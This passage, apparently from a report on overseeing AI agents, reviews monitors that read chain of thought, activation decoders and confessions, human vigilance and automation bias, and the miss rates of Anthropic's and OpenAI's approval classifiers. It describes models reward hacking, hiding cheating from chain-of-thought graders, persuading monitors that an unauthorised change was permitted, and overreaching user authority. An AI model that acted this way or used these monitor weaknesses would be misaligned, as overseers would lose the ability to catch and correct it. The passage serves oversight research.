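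*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes a way to ask more open questions. The researchers gave a model a hidden instruction, such as a persona to adopt, followed by an ordinary prompt, and recorded only the activations from the ordinary prompt. They then trained a copy of the model, the decoder, to answer questions about the hidden instruction from those activations. The decoder identified personas better than earlier methods of reading activations. It can help where the text is ambiguous. For example, a model playing Alan Turing may give similar answers to one playing Claude Shannon, another founder of computer science.

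In this experiment the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the instructions, so they did not have to train the decoder on human guesses. This avoids the reporter's problem only for facts that someone can plant. We don't yet know whether the decoder would be equally accurate about information that only the agent has. Larger models were better at decoding their own activations, which gives a developer another reason to use a monitor closely related to the agent.

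### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to find out what an agent knows would be to ask it, if it had a reason to answer honestly. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines a proposal to reward an agent for the overseer's opinion of its action plus the informativeness of its explanation. Such an agent can earn more by keeping quiet when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion. Suppose it would get 10 points for deleting the branches and 3 for a full explanation, but the explanation would reveal the colleague's work and reduce the 10 to 2. The agent would earn 5 points by explaining and 10 by keeping quiet.

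OpenAI's work on "confessions", published in December 2025, separates the two rewards. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it followed them. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. An agent trained this way would keep its 10 points for the deletion and earn more by admitting it.

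OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The miss rate, as defined here, would be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. A model also can't confess to a mistake it doesn't know it made, such as the agent's false belief that the branches are old.

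A model's honest reports are useful only to the extent that it has access to its own states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it did and named the concept before the concept had affected its writing, so it can't have worked out the answer by rereading its own text. With the best choice of layer and injection strength, it succeeded about 20% of the time.

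That is a miss rate of about 80%, which is too high for a reliable monitor. The experiment is still evidence that a model can have some information about itself that a reader of its transcript lacks. More capable models did better, so this ability may grow. But an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and detecting it is different from detecting that a plan rests on a false belief.

### The price of access

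A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also reads the agent's justifications, and may be persuaded by them. The chain of thought in the branch example contains the fact that should stop the deletion, but it also contains an argument for going ahead. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra presented an unauthorised change as permitted, and a monitor with full access accepted this. An agent can mislead a monitor unintentionally, since it may sincerely believe a bad argument, and a monitor with the same training is likely to find that argument convincing. Letting a monitor read the reasoning therefore removes some of the independence that a new context provides.

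Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions, and a monitor that sees only the actions catches 60. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning catches 25 of the other 40, but misses 10 of the original 60 because the agent persuades it not to flag them. It catches 75 in total, so access to the reasoning helps. If the actions were more obviously harmful and the first monitor caught 90, the reasoning could expose at most 10 more, and the same loss of 10 would cancel any gain. This is a good reason to withhold the agent's reasoning in some designs, including Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code. A developer could also run both monitors and block any action that either one flags. In the first case, they would catch 85 together, but the developer would have to deal with both monitors' false alarms.

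Reading an agent's reasoning can also cause false alarms. In coding tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's monitor flagged runs in which the model had tried a forbidden shortcut and then removed it, because the reasoning looked suspicious even though the finished work was clean. A monitor that reads reasoning has to decide whether to count bad ideas against an agent that dropped them.

The larger problem arises when a developer trains the agent on what the monitor finds. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a coding test by cheating and 0.6 on average for an honest attempt. The developer adds a grader that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.8 if the model mentions cheating. Cheating openly now earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. A model that cheats therefore gains 0.8 points by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, whereas before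 the penalty it gained nothing by doing so.

For this reason, OpenAI's policy is not to let automated graders score the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It fears that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning would learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. The accidental grading mentioned earlier broke this policy for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood adds that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relied little on reading their reasoning, so the mistakes mattered less than they would have for OpenAI.

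Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks after being told not to. One run included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to limit how far a model drifts from its starting version. The model in that run learned to cheat with reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the model without the penalty cheated openly. A plausible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written "I will cheat", so the penalty discouraged those words. The comparison covers only two runs, and the researchers present it as a small follow-up. But OpenAI also says it is fairly confident that no significant grading of the reasoning took place in Astra's training, and Astra's control of its reasoning rose anyway.

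The same danger applies to the other sources. A model trained to lower a probe's score could learn to stop the harmful behaviour or to represent it in a form the probe doesn't detect. Confessions are a partial exception, since the training rewards admitting the fault. But if the judge can't check whether a confession is true, it will reward whatever sounds true, which brings back the problem of the reporter that predicts what people believe.

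### What a person can borrow

A person can also read a chain of thought, a probe's score or a confession, if the developer allows it. Outsiders often get less access than the developer's own monitor. When the UK institute tested Astra, it found that the reasoning summaries available to ordinary users were missing for up to 80% of the reasoning in long simulated cyber tasks, according to OpenAI's system card. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's chain of thought for two days. It never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so when it measured how often Astra mentioned being tested, it had to use an older model, GPT-5.5, for comparison.

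Some outsiders are now getting more access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for staff from four organisations, including Apollo, to work inside the company. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can receive model checkpoints, training data and access to the monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the models' internal states. thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

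The programmer with the branches needs much less. A harness could show her the sentence about the colleague's change next to the "approve" button. But someone has to pick that sentence out of what may be many pages of reasoning, and if a model does it, she sees what that model selected. Astra's compressed style makes the selection harder, since the UK institute found more unclear phrases in its reasoning than in that of earlier models.

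Activations are even less accessible to her, because a person can't interpret a list of 8,000 numbers. She can use a probe, which detects one fixed thing, or a decoder like the one Pan describes, which lets her ask her own questions. Either way, she depends on a tool trained on that particular model, and the decoder is a copy of the model it reads. She can still judge for herself whether the deletion is acceptable, but she relies on another internal monitor to find out what the agent knew. Introspection is the hardest for her to use. She can ask the agent what it notices about its own states, but she can't tell a correct report from a plausible guess unless researchers have deliberately altered those states.

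Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing models to become less effective. He wants developers to agree on limits to how far they advance their models until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought.

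## The human overseer: attention, deference and skill

The programmer may have everything she needs on the screen, including the sentence about her colleague's change, and still approve the deletion. She may have stopped paying attention after hundreds of harmless commands. She may assume that the software would have warned her, or she may no longer know the repository well because the agent now does most of the work in it. These failures have different causes and need different remedies, though people call them all human error.

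### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching for small blips on radar screens. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal jumps, about one a second. It made a double jump twelve times in half an hour, at irregular intervals, and the volunteer had to press a key each time. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found a similar decline, which was usually complete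 within 20 to 35 minutes.

False alarms also decline over time, so a drop in detections doesn't necessarily mean that tired people see less well. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make such judgements, separates an observer's sensitivity (how well she can tell a signal from a non-signal) from her criterion (how much evidence she needs before she reports a signal). Many studies found that only the criterion had changed. Sensitivity fell mainly in very demanding tasks, for example when signals were faint or events came quickly. The criterion may change because volunteers learn how rare the signals are and adjust.

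A calculation shows how much this adjustment can matter. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous each command looks. For harmless commands, her impressions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and for harmful ones a bell curve with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. She objects when her impression exceeds a threshold t. If a share p of commands is harmful and she wants to make as few errors as possible, her best threshold is

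t = 3/2 + (1/3) × ln((1 − p) / p).

When half the commands are harmful, the threshold t is 1.5 and the reviewer misses about 7% of the harmful ones. When one in 1,000 is harmful, t rises to 3.8 and she misses 79%, although she can tell harmful commands from harmless ones as well as before. An employer who judges reviewers only by how often they are right therefore gives them a reason to approve nearly everything. If she instead treats a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold drops to about 2.3 and her miss rate to 23%.

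Rest breaks may not help much with this. Training with more frequent signals might, since the National Academies' chapter reports that volunteers who trained this way did better later, even when signals were rare. Slowing the stream of events might also help, because people detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

Mackworth's volunteers had to notice the double jump unprompted, like a person watching an agent's actions scroll past. An approval prompt stops the agent until the programmer answers, so she can't overlook the command, although approval fatigue may still make her answer carelessly. Reading a command is also more complex than watching a pointer, and experiments on complex displays have had mixed results. In one experiment, the performance of people watching three displays declined from the first signal onwards. In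 others, people watching between six and 36 sources missed signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours. The half-hour figure may therefore not apply to someone reading commands, but the effect of rarity probably does.

### Deferring to a monitor

An overseer often has her own monitor that flags whatever looks dangerous. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how such help affects people's attention. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. This half knew the computer could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

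Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Skitka's report *Automation* gives the average results:

| Measure | With the computer's help | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the computer did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the computer handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
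| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first two rows show the two forms of automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the system.

The published abstract emphasises that people without the computer did better, which is true of the events the computer got wrong. Over all 100 events, people with the computer did better, because it was usually right. An airline might accept that trade-off if every event mattered equally, but it is harder for an agent's overseer to accept, because she is mainly there to catch the harmful actions that the monitor failed to flag.

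A monitor that catches most harmful actions can still leave its user worse off. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful commands and the overseer acts on every flag. If she checks the unflagged commands as carefully as the students without a computer did, she misses 3% of the remaining 10%, so 0.3% of harmful commands get through. If she checks them as carelessly as the students with a computer did, she misses 41% of them, so 4.1% get through, which is more than the 3% she would have missed with no monitor. Her errors are then no longer independent of the monitor's. These miss rates come from students pressing buttons, so they only illustrate the risk.

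The students believed on average that the computer announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain the result. Those who thought the computer let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can be misleading, and that training and new procedures don't address all the causes. Some deference is reasonable, because approval by a monitor with a 10% miss rate can reduce the risk from one harmful command in 1,000 to about one in 9,900, as calculated earlier. At that lower risk, if the reviewer in the bell-curve example sets her threshold to make as few errors as possible, she misses 94% of the harmful commands that reach her.

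Experience offers limited protection against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. It appeared when other tasks competed for a person's attention, as they normally do for a programmer who runs an agent so that she can work on something else.

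Skitka also tested some remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Pairs missed as many unannounced events as individuals did, about 1.85 out of six. Showing the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed. The second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment doesn't show what a second person with no other duties would add.

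### Losing the skill to judge

An attentive and sceptical overseer still has to know what a wrong action looks like. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can erode that knowledge in industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators to do the rest, monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform more like a beginner when something goes wrong, which is when the plant most needs an expert.

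The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies this to knowledge work, with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. On this argument, a better system can weaken oversight by giving overseers less practice. The article offers no measurements of lost skill, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some from doctors at four centres in Poland. Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of examinations. After they began using it, the figure was 22% for examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

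Programmers who use an AI assistant may fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is close to what a reviewer does. The trial covered a single short task, and neither study measured how many of an AI system's errors people would catch.

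The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This seems sensible, but it uses some of the time the employer wanted to save.

### The test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

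Uber's safety driver had to watch the road and the system while keeping her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet and take control in an emergency.

The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent but held back the brakes. Uber had designed it to do this to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the driver take over. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

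The driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The driver was distracted from the start of the trip, so the decline in attention over time that Mackworth measured explains little here. The NTSB blamed automation complacency, which increases as a system becomes more reliable because people are worse at detecting rare failures. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

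Uber's decisions made the driver's failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from its cars, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The software's designers were relying on her to handle emergencies, although she was leaving the driving to the software. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

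After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB regarded the second operator as a layer of safety, which seems to conflict with Skitka's finding about pairs. But a colleague in the next seat can discourage a driver from streaming a television show, an effect her experiment didn't test.

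### What the law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interpret, overrule and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, but usually not an agent that tidies a code repository.

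The article adds a rule for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses on its high-risk list, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The researcher Johann Laux, speaking on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface* while the delay was still a proposal, attributed it to a lack of technical standards. Under the law, a person should reduce the risks, but organisations still lack detailed guidance on how that person should do so.

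Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias can help overseers avoid some errors. Awareness made students less likely to follow a wrong instruction, which resembles accepting a false match. But it did not help them notice events that the computer had failed to announce, so it may do little for an overseer whose system fails to flag a danger.

The two-person rule requires reviewers to confirm a match separately, and its value depends largely on how independent their judgments are. Two reviewers who each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches would both confirm 4% of them if their errors were independent, but 12% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because two faces that look alike to one person will often look alike to another. A second reviewer who knows that the first has already agreed may add even less.

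### Whether such rules make systems safer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check reassures the public without making the algorithm safer. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the system's operators. Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

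Laux supports part of this argument. He says people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

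Other researchers accept that oversight often fails but see this as a design problem. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation must appoint and train people for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the power to act.

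Gaube and colleagues also spread the work over several groups of people. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports while the system is in use, a developer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the model. In Tempe, Uber relied almost entirely on the person in the car. If supervisors had regularly reviewed the recordings, they might have discovered that drivers were using their phones, which the drivers could not be relied on to report themselves.

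Laux wants organisations to test their overseers. An organisation can give an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to record that it has instructed her. To know whether the instructions work, it would have to test whether she follows them as intended. He admits that such tests are slower and more expensive than checklists.

Green and his critics all want evidence that oversight works, and they disagree mainly about what to do without such evidence. Green would keep the system out of use. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible, and their paper offers a definition, a template and a research agenda but doesn't measure whether harm is reduced. Green's first premise may be too pessimistic, since Skitka's students missed only 3% of the same events when they had no computer to rely on. But his worry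 about legitimacy applies to any rule that an organisation can satisfy by naming a person. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no maximum miss rate, so much will depend on whether the technical standards require tests.

### What a person brings

Knowing what she meant by "old branches" gives the programmer one advantage over any reviewing model, which has to guess from a few words. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that full automation often works best for rigid tasks in which failure is unlikely, and contrasts these with decisions in changing environments. Acting on a vague request in a repository that other people are using is a decision of the second kind. A contractor who approves commands for strangers lacks the programmer's advantage because, like the model, he has only their words to go on.

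A human overseer's errors may also overlap less with the agent's than a second model's would, but automation bias can remove this benefit. If she approves whatever the reviewing model approves, she repeats its errors.

She can also explain the decision to the colleague whose work disappeared, and her employer can hold her responsible for it. This accountability may affect how carefully she checks. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Trying to make the pilots accountable didn't significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. A manager probably can't make someone feel accountable just by announcing who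 is responsible. It would also be unfair to hold someone responsible who had neither the time nor the information to decide well.

Finally, the programmer's right to refuse a command comes from her employer or from her ownership of the work. It remains if the software changes, although she still needs a working way to stop the agent in time. A reviewing model can block a command only because the harness sends it the command and acts on its decision, and anyone who can change the harness can remove that power. The programmer can also do more than allow or block a command. She can ask the colleague about the branch, withdraw the agent's access to the shared server, or decide to delete old branches herself.

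## Human approval and AI review of the same actions

Coding agents allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of overseer, because a model now makes many of the approval decisions that users used to make. When Anthropic introduced a classifier for this purpose in March 2026, Claude Code users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. The company wanted to reduce approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as approval requests accumulate.

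Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. For these users the classifier replaces little or no review, so it can make them safer even if it reviews actions less well than a careful person would.

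### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder do too, because the user can inspect them later through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends any user rule that would allow arbitrary code to run, since such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

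When the agent issues the command to delete the old branches, the classifier receives the programmer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and outputs, the classifier became worse at catching overreaching actions. Anthropic also tried giving it only the tool calls. This produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for, because it didn't have the request. A drawback of the chosen design is that the classifier receives the names of the branches in the command, but not the list that would show who last worked on them.

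The classifier checks the action against more than twenty rules, including bans on irreversibly destroying data and sending it outside the organisation. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, so a request to clean up branches doesn't permit deleting a batch of them.

The AI review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block the action when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. This second stage can overturn a block but can't block an action that the first stage allowed, so it can reduce false alarms but may also let through actions that the first stage was right to block.

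After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. It might delete only the branches on the programmer's own machine, or ask her. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents, and the classifier checks the assignment before it is sent. In the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of a user's request, so a task that no person asked for would look fully authorised.

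Anthropic's first results show what each stage contributes:

| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the share of overreaching actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a model to notice as well.

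In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every command carefully.

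### The trial with 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic published a trial of how carefully people read permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment, away from their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

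The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

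By these counts, such a tester would also add little to the classifier. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, testers stopped six, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Automation bias can't easily explain the shortfall, since the testers were answering ordinary prompts without a classifier to rely on. More likely, some commands looked less alarming than others to both the testers and the classifier.

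Approval fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. Even early in a session, they stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. Some may already have had the habit of clicking "approve". They also had no code of their own to lose and probably wanted to finish the task. The drop may not be entirely due to fatigue, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may be overrepresented among those tested late.

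It is also unclear how skilled the testers were. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2026). A programmer working in her own repository might do much better, but she would have to do more than six times as well to match the classifier on these commands.

More seriously, the trial gives no false-alarm rate for either side. A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. The classifier probably didn't do well just by blocking nearly everything, since its false-alarm rate in March was 0.4%, but that figure came from different actions and an earlier version.

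Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode. If they followed Anthropic's advice and approved production changes by hand, the manual sessions would have had more opportunities for serious harm.

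### Reviewing plans and reviewing commands

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, however, they rejected 39% of them.

Neither figure measures how often reviewers miss harmful actions. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate may mean only that most commands are fine. Users who approve 97% reject 30 commands in every 1,000 and could still miss the harmful one. A user may also reject a plan because she prefers a different design, not because she noticed a danger. The trial is therefore much better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate.

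Still, people who reject two plans in five must be reading at least some of them. A plan arrives before the work starts and is usually in ordinary language. The user is the best judge of whether it describes what she wants, and rejecting one that doesn't gets her a better result. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts work already under way to ask about a line of code that is nearly always harmless.

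Suppose the agent had written, "I will delete every branch on the shared server that nobody has changed for 90 days." The programmer would have a good chance of noticing the words "shared server", or of remembering that her team leaves release branches unchanged for months. In the command itself, the same mistake might be just a short option and a search pattern, which are easier to miss. But a plan that said only "delete old branches" would hide the mistake, and an agent can depart from a plan after she approves it, so the commands still need to be checked. An approved plan may make checking them harder for a classifier that already interprets a user's consent too broadly.

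Experienced users seem to keep supervising agents, but in a different way. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a secondhand summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for signs that the work is going wrong, though they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks.

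*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar choices at three of Anthropic's customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but approves by hand the comments that Claude writes on colleagues' code. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, returns to checking each call when the agent works on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three keep human attention for a few actions whose consequences they understand well. Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product, so their choices don't show what users typically do.

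Zhou also leaves agents running overnight and receives finished pull requests in the morning. Reviewing a pull request can catch faults in the proposed code before it is merged, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a branch overnight.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released Auto-review, an optional reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and Auto-review handles Codex's requests to go beyond those limits. Deleting branches on a shared server would normally require such a request, because the command needs the network.

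This reviewer sees the tool outputs, which Anthropic's classifier doesn't get. According to OpenAI, the reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out who last changed a branch before approving the deletion.

In the snapshot of 10,000 actions mentioned earlier, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues report a general reduction in interruptions of roughly 200-fold.

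A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by other means. Codex abandons the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for a single retry, but while Auto-review is on, the reviewer reviews the action again and considers her approval along with other factors. It can deny the action again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The user can still change the settings or run the command herself.

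Trębacz and colleagues report these results from OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three categories of attack | 0.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% |

They consider many of the additional misses in the broader injection test too minor to block. The last figure is lower partly because the test counts a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. Anthropic's 17% came from real overreaching actions, which may be harder to recognise than invented ones, so these results don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

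OpenAI tested the reviewer on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The test therefore used human approval as the standard. The other 0.9% may be false alarms, or they may include dangerous requests that users had approved without careful checking. After the August trial, it is hard to regard users' approvals as a reliable standard.

### What outsiders found

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own products, and both companies benefit if users trust them. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

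Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently stress-tested auto mode in April. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised in each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked on the requests in isolated copies of the environment.

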